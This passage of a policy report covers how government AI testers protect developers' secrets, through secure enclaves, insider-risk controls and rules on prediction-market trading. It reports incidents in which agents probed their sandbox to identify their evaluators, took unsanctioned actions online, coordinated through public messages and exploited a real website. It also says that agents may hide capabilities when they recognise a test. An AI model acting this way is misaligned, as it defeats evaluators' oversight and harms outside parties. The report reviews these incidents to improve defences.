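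The access that makes these methods possible also makes a leak more harmful. Marlow can cancel a stolen key but not stolen weights, and a thief can remove the safeguards with the same fine-tuning that the tester uses. If losing the weights would do a hundred times as much harm as losing the transcripts, a facility holding the weights would have to be a hundred times less likely to have them stolen than one holding the transcripts for the expected harm to be equal. Few government offices could show that they meet that standard.

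Deep access is therefore easiest to justify when its results could change a decision. Marlow and the tester could start with remote queries and agree in advance what would trigger deeper access. The surprising hacking scores on day 10 would be a good reason to send two specialists to Marlow's premises. Shipping the weights to a government building would be harder to justify, because the 30 days might be over before the building was ready.

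### How a secure enclave works

An enclave could in principle give the tester more access than remote queries do while keeping Tern's weights hidden. Suppose the tester wants to ask Tern 500 secret biology questions. Marlow must not see the questions, and the tester must not get the weights.

Ordinary computers encrypt files on disk but work on readable data in memory, where the machine's operator can see it. An enclave's processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so an operator who inspects the memory or the disk finds only scrambled data.

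Marlow and the tester need to know what software is running inside, since a malicious program could copy their secrets out. They find out through attestation, cryptographic proof of which code is running. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the application, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs a report listing the hashes. The report also includes a one-time random number from Marlow and another from the tester, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

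A hash shows only which software is running, so Marlow and the tester still have to decide whether to trust that software. If the source code is open, they can read it. They also need reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Without reproducible builds, the running program might not match the source code they read.

Once the hashes match, both sides send their secrets through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The enclave runs a program only after both have approved it. This is a problem when the program is itself secret, as Marlow's code for running Tern may be. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list of basic mathematical steps that cannot send data anywhere. Marlow can then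 hide how it combines the steps, and the tester can be fairly confident that the hidden code does not send the test questions out of the enclave.

Finally, the enclave sends the outputs both sides approved to the recipients they chose, then shuts down. Releasing only a single score reveals little about either side's secrets, but the tester cannot tell from it if the scoring program misread half the answers. Releasing the full answers lets experts judge for themselves, but may put dangerous instructions on the tester's ordinary computers. Marlow also has to check that the tester's program does not hide pieces of the weights in harmless-looking results.

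Both sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer, which could break the protection if they worked together. The manufacturer's lowest-level software is also closed, so nobody else can rebuild it. A flaw in any layer of software could expose everything. Attestation also does not show that the version of Tern in the enclave is the one the public will get, so Marlow could supply a weaker one. The parties could record a hash of the tested weights and compare it with the deployed weights at launch, but someone would have to inspect Marlow's public servers to do so. Beers and Toner list protection against this kind of swap among possible future features.

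The approval step may be the biggest practical drawback. A human tester who sees something strange will naturally want to try a variation at once. In an enclave, each new program needs Marlow's approval, which takes time and reveals what the tester suspects. Agreeing in advance on a flexible program that can run any questions the tester loads would solve most of this for question sets, but it would not help much with an open-ended attack on the safeguards.

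### What the two pilots achieved

In 2024 AISI and Anthropic tested an enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that later signed a research agreement with CAISI. AISI supplied biology questions and the program that put them to the model. The enclave hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from AISI, although Anthropic could read AISI's program. Each side could approve or block every computation, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the approved code. According to Beers and Toner, the run took under two hours once the model and the questions were in place.

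The trial involved no real secrets. The model was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset, of which the trial used only five rows, according to Trask and colleagues. The trial did show that a government body and a company could jointly control a test, but neither had anything to lose if the protection failed. The test took two hours, but it was too small to give a useful estimate of how long testing a leading model would take.

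The *Double Blind Evals* pilot, which Trask and colleagues described in November 2026, used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, held back from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. The enclave ran on Google's cloud and combined an Intel processor with one NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. In a second run, Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

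Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they take from NVIDIA and did not measure themselves. They do not say how much an enclave costs. Whichever side launches the enclave pays for it, and gains only the power to switch it off. Trask and colleagues think the main burden now is the work of lawyers, who have to negotiate agreements, and engineers, who have to review code. Marlow and the tester would need to finish most of that work before a 30-day test begins, however cheap or fast the enclave is.

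The pilot also fell short of the design in several ways. Google's engineers found it too hard to rebuild the model from openly available components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code that handled its prompts. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders could not reproduce individual builds because each one uses a private signing key. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

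These gaps required AVERI to trust Google a great deal, even though AVERI was trying to hide its prompts from Google. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the uninspected code and vouched for the result. Google risked less because its weights never left its own cloud. The pilot therefore supports the claim that an enclave makes leaks of test questions less likely, especially accidental ones, but it is much weaker evidence that an enclave could stop a determined developer from reading them. A more convincing trial would use an independent verifier and a cloud that neither side controls.

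The other limit is scale, because an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold the parameters. Trask and colleagues plan to link many chips through encrypted connections, but neither pilot did this. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had also been on the market since 2025, so the pilot that used it involved no release information and no deadline.

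Beers and Toner concluded from the earlier trial that developers could no longer cite privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion goes too far for a large unreleased model, but it is more reasonable for a question set and a model that fits on a few chips. In that case, a developer that refuses should now have to explain why an enclave would not work. Beers and Toner also recognise that technology cannot compel a developer to take part. In the projects they describe, the owner could reject any question, and they suggest legislation might be needed where owners refuse important research.

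American testers have started work on the same technology. Collins (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, reports that CAISI's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined covers PySyft, the software behind both pilots. The two organisations want to make rigorous tests possible when intellectual property, data protection or national security prevents the parties from sharing a model, its data or a benchmark. NIST expects to use the lessons in voluntary standards. The agreement is for research, so it does not show that CAISI tests unreleased models in enclaves. The public may also hear little about the results, because CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

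Enclaves can make evaluations more accountable to the public, because a tester could publish the signed attestation next to a score and outsiders could check which program had produced it. But outsiders still could not see the questions or the model, and a correctly run test with badly chosen questions would produce the same kind of attestation as a good test.

### The tested model as a route for leaks

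All four arrangements protect Marlow and the tester from each other and from outsiders. They work best when the model only answers questions, but many of the most important tests now involve agents, which use tools, run programs and work for hours towards a goal. An agent can come across confidential information in its surroundings and pass it on without being asked.

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an April 2026 experiment in which staff blocked almost all outside network access for a sandboxed agent, OpenClaw, and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was and why. The agent learned the names of the institute and an operator, a timeline of research themes, which cloud company the institute used, and how part of the institute's internal systems fitted together. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the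 agent repeatedly recovered the same information.

Staff had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover, not how often it would investigate without being told to. The result is still worrying because many tests require agents to use outside websites and services. AISI points out that an agent could include sensitive details in its requests to those services, either through its own reasoning or because someone had planted malicious instructions for it to read. For Marlow, even a mention of the institute's name alongside an unreleased model could reveal that a launch is near. AISI's code names for companies and exercises help here only if they are also used in every system an agent can see.

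The discovery can also spoil the test, because an agent that works out who is testing it may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Removing every identifying detail protects the tester's secrets, but the agent may still recognise a test because the environment is unnaturally empty. Filling the environment with realistic but false details may work better, although this takes more effort, including keeping the details consistent.

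The July cyber tests showed the second half of the problem, which is that an agent can act on the outside world. The AI Security Institute tested seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the exercise realistic, so none of these actions involved breaking out of the sandbox. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

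One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. The institute treated this mainly as a safety problem, but it was also a confidentiality problem, because anyone who reads a public message about a secret test learns that the test exists. The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. Staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days, and a leak of release information would have taken only seconds.

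In a related incident, according to OpenAI, an outside evaluator called Irregular connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and an OpenAI model exploited a real website that it treated as part of the simulation. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data, paused the tests and added safeguards. Better judgement about internet access would have prevented only the AISI incident, because AISI had opened its connection on purpose. Testers also need to check that their systems are set up the way they intended.

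The AI Security Institute had promised to make three changes before resuming the high-risk cyber tests it paused after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it had made them, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and called this the first phase of the work.

The first change is tighter control of internet access. Staff must now justify an internet connection, which cyber exercises used to have as standard, and the network controls are meant to allow only the connections a test needs. This change reduces the risk of leaks the most, but it also makes the tests less realistic. Real attackers can use the whole internet, and a model may look less dangerous than it is if the tester blocks a tool it would have used.

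The institute has also introduced live monitoring, which can flag or block an action during a test. This should shorten delays like the one in July, but it gives another person or system access to every transcript. If the monitor is an AI model that a competitor of Marlow's runs on its own servers, that competitor receives Tern's unreleased answers. The tester should run the monitor on machines it controls, or at least tell Marlow whose model it is.

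Finally, the institute has redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions. In its August report, it promised to set limits in advance on how far such behaviour could go and to run extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These checks should catch misconfigured prompts like those in July, but they address only part of the problem, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

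So far the evidence that these changes work comes from the institute itself. The institute planned an independent review of the incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which could provide a better check. But Australian officials have reached similar conclusions. *Securing AI testing environments*, their November 2026 guidance for tests with safeguards reduced or disabled, recommends giving agents few permissions, using login credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on written instructions or on the model's built-in safeguards. That advice fits the July incident, because the institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone and had assumed that their training made this unnecessary.

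### Checking logs, transcripts, cloud settings and deletion

A tester that has chosen a good arrangement still needs to check that it works as described. Logs are the easiest part to get wrong because so many systems create them automatically. Before day 1, the tester should list every system that will record part of the test, including Marlow's servers, the cloud company's servers and any monitoring tools. It can then send a harmless made-up phrase through the whole process and search for it to find any systems missing from the list.

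Marlow can run the same search on its own servers while an independent inspector watches. If Marlow's next model can complete the phrase, the tester's questions have probably reached its training data. Failure to complete it proves little, because models do not memorise everything they train on.

Transcripts need more protection than ordinary logs because they can contain working attacks, but investigators may need them for months. After the July incident, the AI Security Institute scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts read them. It also began auditing past tests for similar behaviour that staff might have missed. Its publications list shows it was still releasing analysis of the incident on 23 October, 87 days after discovering it.

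The tester can keep transcripts longer at lower risk by storing working jailbreaks separately, recording who opens each file, and saving a hash of each transcript to show that nobody has altered it. Access records also help against people who misuse valid access, but they will not stop someone who reads a file for a legitimate reason from remembering what it says.

The most direct way to check that a test environment is isolated is to try to reach a forbidden outside address from inside it before the model starts. If the attempt succeeds, the run should not begin. Cloud settings can change during a test, so staff should repeat the check after every change to the system. This check would probably have caught the mistake in a test like Irregular's, in which nobody meant to connect the environment to the internet.

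AI models can help to find subtler errors. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published a post about an exercise in which its engineers used leading models to search its research platform for faulty cloud settings. The post appeared less than three weeks before the agents' unsanctioned actions began. Even a perfect search might not have prevented them, because staff had chosen to allow the internet access. Someone outside the test team therefore needs to question the approved settings as well as look for errors. Searching the platform this way also creates a confidentiality risk, because it gives the model information about the platform's weak points, and the model's developer may keep a record.

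Deletion is the hardest step to verify, because a tester can show that a file has gone from one place but not that no copy exists anywhere. The law and the agreement determine when records must be deleted. The tester can make deletion technically easier by encrypting each test's records with a separate key and destroying the key on the agreed date. Forgotten backups then become unreadable, as long as nobody has saved an unencrypted copy. When an enclave shuts down, its memory also becomes unreadable, but the outputs it has already released are unaffected.

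A second team should then try to undo the deletion by restoring a file from backup or logging in with an old key. If either attempt works, the deletion has failed. It may also have failed if the storage bill stays the same after a large deletion, or if a search finds Tern's name in a shared chat channel. The tester should keep a short record of what kinds of material it destroyed, when, and who checked. This record would contain none of Marlow's secrets, so auditors and legislators could see it even if they can see nothing else about the test.

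## Insider risk among staff, secondees and contractors

Even if a tester destroys every key on day 30, the people who tested Tern will still remember what they saw. Insider risk comes from people the programme trusts: its own staff, contractors, and secondees (people on loan from a company, a university or another agency). They can cause a leak in four ways, and a control that stops one may not stop another.

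### Four kinds of leak

Theft for a rival or a foreign state is probably the most damaging insider risk, because the thief chooses the most valuable information. In a 2024 US indictment, prosecutors alleged that a Google engineer copied data about the company's AI supercomputers into a note-taking program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A security system that checked only for copies of the original files would probably have missed this.

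A person can trade on release information without copying anything. For example, a tester who hears on day 29 that Marlow has moved its launch can place a bet from home that evening.

When a disclosure is careless, investigators have no motive to look for. *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, reports that parts of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan became public through a new federal website in June 2025. That case did not involve testers, but a draft report on Tern could get out the same way.

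Finally, a tester may deliberately disclose confidential information because they think Marlow or the government is hiding a danger. The law protects some of these disclosures, so a programme should not try to prevent all of them.

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each control works, since trials in AI testing programmes are lacking.

| Control | Theft | Trading | Carelessness | Public-interest disclosure |
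|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Finds some existing debts, lies and foreign ties | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Declared shareholdings and job talks | Reveals some motives | Useful for shares, weak for anonymous bets | No effect | No effect |
| Project-by-project access | Strong | Strong | Strong | Limits what one person can reveal, and who can notice wrongdoing |
| Two-person approval for exports | Strong for files, useless for memories | No effect | Strong | Can block lawful evidence as well |
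| Logging and monitoring | Finds unusual copying | Shows who knew the date | Finds mistakes sooner | Can expose lawful whistleblowers |
| Departure checks | Recover devices and cancel keys | Little effect | Find forgotten copies | Offer a chance to raise concerns |
| Limits on later employment | Delay a rival's benefit | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Lawful reporting channel | Lets colleagues report suspicions | Same | Encourages people to admit mistakes | Strong |

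### Vetting and need-to-know

British civil servants must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which checks identity, recent employment, the right to work and unspent convictions. People who regularly handle SECRET material need a Security Check, which adds a search of financial and Security Service records. Regular access to TOP SECRET material requires Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the person's finances and private life. In its job advertisements, AISI has required the baseline check, stated a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and reserved higher levels for particular roles. AISI's staff therefore need the baseline check, but the people who test models may not all have passed the Security Check.

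In the United States, anyone who handles classified information, including the NSA's testers, needs a security clearance. People can handle commercial secrets without one unless the government has classified them. A CAISI evaluator could therefore read Marlow's account of its safeguards after only the ordinary background investigation for federal staff.

Vetting mostly examines a person's past, so it can find an undisclosed debt but can't predict a job offer six months later. Higher levels of clearance can take months, and the Security Check normally requires five years of residence in Britain, which rules out some of the foreign specialists a testing programme would like to hire. Even a cleared biologist has no need to read transcripts of Tern's cyberattacks, so access has to be limited to the projects each person works on.

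The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking something during a test, by accident or on purpose. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 200 people, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak and that one person's leak does not affect another's. Neither assumption is quite true. The 20 people left on a smaller list may be the specialists a foreign state most wants to recruit, and a faulty shared folder can expose everyone's work at once. The result also covers only one test. If the same 20 people run ten tests a year at the same risk per test, the yearly chance of a leak is back to 18%. A programme should therefore count how many people can access how many projects, and remove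 people when their part of the work ends, because need-to-know fails if access lists only grow.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, similarly recommends that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and run insider-threat programmes. The advice is meant for developers, but it would also suit a government tester that holds weights or a fine-tuned variant of Tern.

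Two-person approval adds protection when a file has to leave the project's systems. One person prepares the export, and another who did not work on it opens the file before approving it. This catches the analyst who attaches a full transcript instead of a score table, and it means a thief has to fool or recruit a colleague. But colleagues can be too obliging. The Google indictment also alleged that another employee scanned the engineer's badge at an office entrance while the engineer was in China. Approvers who regularly clear large files within seconds are not reading them.

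### Monitoring and false alarms

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in 2011, after a soldier passed a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The order requires agencies that operate or use classified computer networks to run insider-threat programmes. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require each agency to put a senior official in charge, combine relevant information from its security, personnel and counterintelligence offices, monitor what users do on classified networks, and train cleared employees when they start and every year afterwards.

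These standards bind the NSA, and also the Commerce Department where it uses classified networks. CAISI may keep much of Marlow's material on unclassified systems, where the standards are not binding and can serve only as a model. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 could extend them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials were expected to include insider-risk rules in it. But a developer outside the framework cannot tell from public documents whether its secrets would get the same protection as classified ones.

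Monitoring software compares each person's activity with what seems normal and flags exceptions, such as a large download at midnight. Suppose one of 200 people is hostile, and the software flags 90% of hostile people and 2% of everyone else. On average it will flag 0.9 hostile people and about four of the other 199, so only about one in five flags will be correct.

Even this example overstates how often flags are correct, because it assumes that a hostile person is present. If only one in ten programmes of this size has one, about one flag in 45 is correct. The example also covers only one round of monitoring. If the software's errors are independent each month, it will flag about 43 of the 199 innocent people at least once in a year. In practice the errors would repeat, so the software would flag fewer innocent people, but it would flag some of them repeatedly.

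A flag therefore justifies looking at the records, but it is far too weak to justify accusing someone or suspending their access. Investigators should first check whether the person's work explains the activity. On day 10, when Tern's hacking scores come out unexpectedly high, the whole cyber team may start working late and downloading transcripts, and the software may flag all of them. A different kind of evidence, such as an undeclared meeting with a competitor, is much more useful than a flag from a second program that detects the same late nights.

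Limiting access to people who need it also makes monitoring more accurate. If the hostile person is one of only 20 people with access, the same software produces an average of 0.9 correct flags and about 0.4 false ones, so roughly 70% of flags are correct. If nobody in the smaller group is hostile, every flag is still wrong.

### Trading on release information

Besides trading shares, someone with release information can use a prediction market to bet on the launch date. A "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on Tern's launch in March costs 40 cents. A tester who knows that Marlow will launch it on 20 March can buy 2,500 contracts for $1,000 and collect $2,500, before fees.

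Suspicious bets have already been placed on AI model releases. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* described a handful of accounts that bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Gizmodo's *The great insider trading reckoning reportedly hits OpenAI* reported an analysis that flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. Thirteen accounts opened within 40 hours of the announcement of OpenAI's browser bet a total of $309,486 on its launch.

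These patterns are grounds for suspicion, but some bettors may have followed public rumours or been lucky. The evidence of misuse is firmer at OpenAI, which fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not say which trades the employee made, so they may not have concerned a model.

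A Google engineer charged with insider trading may also have traded on a model release. According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the engineer risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's internal information and made about $1.2 million. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reported that the information included Google's list of the year's most popular searches. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention model releases, but Dubach's personal blog post, *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, says the same account had earlier made over $150,000 on the launch window of Gemini 3. The charges are allegations, and the Gemini trades have weaker support than the rest.

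People with privileged access to information have been penalised or charged over bets, though none of the cases here involves a government AI tester. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, ordered a former White House teleprompter operator to pay $172,539 (Renshaw, Reuters). The operator had read the president's speeches in advance and bet on which words they would contain. A US soldier has pleaded not guilty to betting on classified plans for a military raid. An outside tester's position is perhaps most like an auditor's, and a KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on audit clients (Tupikova, 2026).

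The law already forbids federal testers to make such trades. The US Department of Agriculture's *Restrictions on Employee Trades in Prediction Markets*, a June 2026 memo, sets out the rules that apply to all federal employees. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, they may not use important non-public information from their jobs to trade event contracts, or pass it to someone else for personal gain. Ethics regulations forbid the same misuse more broadly. A criminal conflict-of-interest law also bars employees from official work that would directly affect a contract they hold. An evaluator who has bet on Tern's launch date therefore may not work on a test that could delay it, even if they had no inside knowledge when they placed the bet. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading in shares covers federal officials.

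Contractors also face legal risk. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* describes how an exchange penalised a video editor for allegedly trading on an employer's unreleased content, in breach of a duty of trust and confidence. A signed confidentiality agreement helps establish that duty for a contractor who tests Tern. In Britain, insider-dealing law covers shares, while the Gambling Act makes cheating at betting a crime. In 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people with that offence over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, which was a secret very similar to a launch date.

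USDA goes further and bars its staff from trading prediction-market contracts related to the department's work, even when they have no inside information. The ban also covers spouses, minor children and other relatives in the household. It does not apply to CAISI, but it would be easy to copy. *Executive branch employees must be banned from prediction markets*, by the campaign group CREW, proposes a wider ban. For career staff who do not file public financial reports, however, that ban would cover only political and military events, so a bet on Tern might fall outside it. None of the 2026 advisories listed by the Office of Government Ethics up to 30 November has prediction markets in its title.

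As the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described it in June, the House version of the 2027 defence bill would ban civilian and military staff of the Defense Department, including those at the NSA, from using important non-public information in prediction markets. This would largely repeat existing law. Under a USDA-style ban, by contrast, investigators would not have to prove what someone knew.

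A testing programme should ban its staff from trading shares in any major AI developer or its main suppliers, or any event contract about AI models. The list of banned investments should stay the same all year. If the programme added Marlow only on day 1 of a test, anyone who read the update would learn that a test had started.

Declarations will catch honest mistakes and some shareholdings, but they are unlikely to reveal an anonymous account in a cousin's name. Exchanges can see more, and in the teleprompter case the surveillance team at the exchange Kalshi flagged the trades to the CFTC, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Former Teleprompter Operator Must Pay Fine After Gambling Scandal*. Testers can help such an investigation by recording who learned of a launch date and when. Marlow should keep the same record, because its employees will usually have known the date for longer.

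### Testers who come from developers

The people who best understand how a leading model might fail often learned this while working for a developer. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. A former employee may still own shares, hope to return, feel loyal to old colleagues, or resent the company, and any of these can distort a test. A tester who knows one company's secrets may also use them unintentionally when examining another's model.

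Commerce rules cover some of this. Staff file public or confidential financial disclosures if their positions require it, and the Office of Government Ethics' *Department of Commerce Plenary Report* examined samples from 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Seeking Non-Federal Employment* (2026) summarises the rules for employees who look for outside work, including those at CAISI. Under federal ethics regulations, an employee must stop working on matters that affect a prospective employer once job talks begin, and sending a CV can be enough to trigger this requirement. A CAISI evaluator who writes to Marlow about a job on day 12 should therefore leave the Tern test that day.

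*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes stricter rules for private auditors of AI companies, who would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. A cooling-off period would reduce conflicts of interest, but a government office might lose its best candidates, because a year is a long time to be away from AI. It would usually be better to hire a former AI company employee at once, require them to sell their shares, and keep them from working on their old employer's models for a year or two. That restriction is much harder to apply to a director, who could not really run an office that tests both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without discussing both companies.

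Collin Burns, a former researcher at both companies, was briefly in this position in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Burns to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wrote that Burns was ousted four days into the job and that many believed hostility towards Anthropic was the reason.

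Neither account accuses Burns of a leak or an undisclosed financial interest. If his connection to Anthropic was the problem, the department could have explained which conflict it saw and why recusal would not solve it. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the department was applying an ethics rule or punishing Anthropic through its former employee.

Fall left in July after three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had ousted him too. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Commerce confirmed that he had resigned, and an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. CyberScoop reported that the department gave no further details. Whatever the reasons, every change of leadership adds another person who knows about unreleased models and no longer answers to the programme.

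### When someone leaves

On a tester's last day, the programme should cancel every login, collect devices, review recent exports and remind the tester in writing what remains secret. It should start this process earlier if it can, because someone who plans to take files may do so before resigning.

American limits on later employment give Marlow only limited protection. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) and a separate Commerce summary for senior employees use a base salary of $197,220 to separate senior from non-senior civilian staff. Federal law permanently bars former employees from representing others before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part. Senior staff also face a one-year limit on lobbying their old department. These rules are meant to prevent the misuse of influence, so they do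 not stop a tester from examining Tern in May and joining Marlow's closest competitor in June.

The Trade Secrets Act may not cover that tester either. It punishes someone who discloses secrets while "being an officer or employee" of the United States, which suggests it does not apply after they leave. It expressly covers private-sector employees who are or were assigned to an agency under one federal exchange scheme, but it does not mention ordinary contractors. Other laws against stealing trade secrets and disclosing classified information still apply after departure, but it is difficult to prove that a former tester used a remembered idea. Each tester should therefore sign a personal promise of confidentiality that continues after they leave.

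Britain can impose more direct limits. Its Business Appointment Rules let departments attach conditions or a waiting period to some civil servants' new jobs for up to two years. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also covers former officials and government contractors, but only for certain subjects, such as intelligence and defence. A waiting period would fully protect Tern's launch date but only partly protect its training methods. A two-year ban on all AI work would protect Marlow better, but few good researchers would accept it without pay.

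### A lawful way to report wrongdoing

Suppose a CAISI tester finds that Tern can help build a biological weapon, and a manager deletes the finding from the report without a good reason. If the tester's confidentiality agreement simply forbids telling anyone, the tester has to choose between staying silent and leaking the finding.

American law protects most federal employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe they are reporting lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can take confidential material to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a department, or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency. Going to a journalist is much riskier, because the protection does not cover public disclosure of classified information or anything a statute specifically forbids them to reveal. Separate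 laws cover contractors and intelligence staff, including those at the NSA.

Federal confidentiality agreements, including CAISI's agreements with its own staff, must state that they do not override employees' rights to report to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel. If Marlow also asks testers to sign its own form, that form should include the same statement. In Britain, a contract term is void if it would prevent a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law, but a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

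Naming a channel in the agreement has practical advantages over relying on the general law. The tester knows whom to call, and the programme can make sure that person has the clearance and technical help to understand the complaint. Marlow benefits too, because its safeguard design is disclosed to one investigator rather than to the press. The named person should not report to the head of the testing programme, who may be the subject of the complaint.

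Executive Order 13587 bars insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. Staff who monitor communications should therefore exclude messages to an inspector general from their searches. If someone files a complaint and is investigated the following week for downloads, an official outside the programme should review the case.

A good internal channel would still leave the public uninformed in some cases. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) and Axios both relied on unnamed sources to describe the unpublished American framework. Testers have good reason to prevent leaks of working jailbreaks, but if they also investigate every conversation with a reporter about policy, the public will lose one of its few sources of information about the programme.

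### Monitoring, recruitment and trust

Government testing bodies compete for staff with companies that usually pay far more, and they have offered little job security. In February 2025 the US administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, and Lawfare cited a report that the cuts might "gut" the agency's AI testing institute. Software that reads employees' messages and wrongly flags them every few months may drive away people who would otherwise accept a lower salary for public service.

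No one knows how many people would refuse or leave because of monitoring. But losing experienced staff also creates insider risk, since each replacement leaves one more former employee who knows about past models and brings in a new one who has to learn the rules. A shortage also pushes programmes towards contractors and secondees, who have other employers to think about.

The best compromise is to closely monitor the systems that hold developers' secrets and leave private phones and accounts alone unless investigators have specific evidence and legal authority. Staff should know what the software records, who sees a flag, and how to respond to one. The programme could also publish yearly totals of flags, investigations and confirmed leaks, without naming models or employees, so the public can judge whether the monitoring works.

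Staff who make mistakes should be able to report them without fearing for their jobs. If a tester emails Tern's scores to the wrong address and says so within five minutes, Marlow may be able to limit the damage. If the tester hides the mistake, it could be weeks before anyone finds out. A sudden fall in reported mistakes may therefore mean that staff have become more careful or afraid to report them.

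## Handling vulnerabilities found during testing

Between days 11 and 20 of Marlow's test, the testers find jailbreaks that work on Tern, and Tern finds a flaw in a real software library. Both discoveries are vulnerability information, but they need different handling because different people can fix them.

### Safeguard weaknesses and software flaws

Marlow can fix a weakness in Tern's safeguards on its own. Tern runs on Marlow's servers, so a new filter protects every customer as soon as Marlow switches it on. Before launch there are no customers to protect, and Marlow can postpone the release if the repair takes too long. This is one reason it mattered that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review could still find problems, but that AISI missed the period when Anthropic could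 change the safeguards before launch.

A tester may find a flaw in a software library that belongs to other people. A single volunteer may maintain the library, many companies may have built it into their products, and hospitals may run those products without knowing they contain it. None of these people signed the testing agreement, but they could be harmed if the tester leaks the flaw or does nothing about it. The tester therefore owes them coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then telling the public once a fix is released or a deadline passes.

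This duty is mostly professional, since neither Britain nor the United States has a general law requiring people who find a flaw to report it. The agreement should therefore let the tester warn the software's owners without Marlow's consent. The warning does not have to mention Tern. AISI had similar obligations to outsiders after its agents' unsanctioned actions in July 2026. AISI worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notified the affected users and businesses, according to Information Security Buzz.

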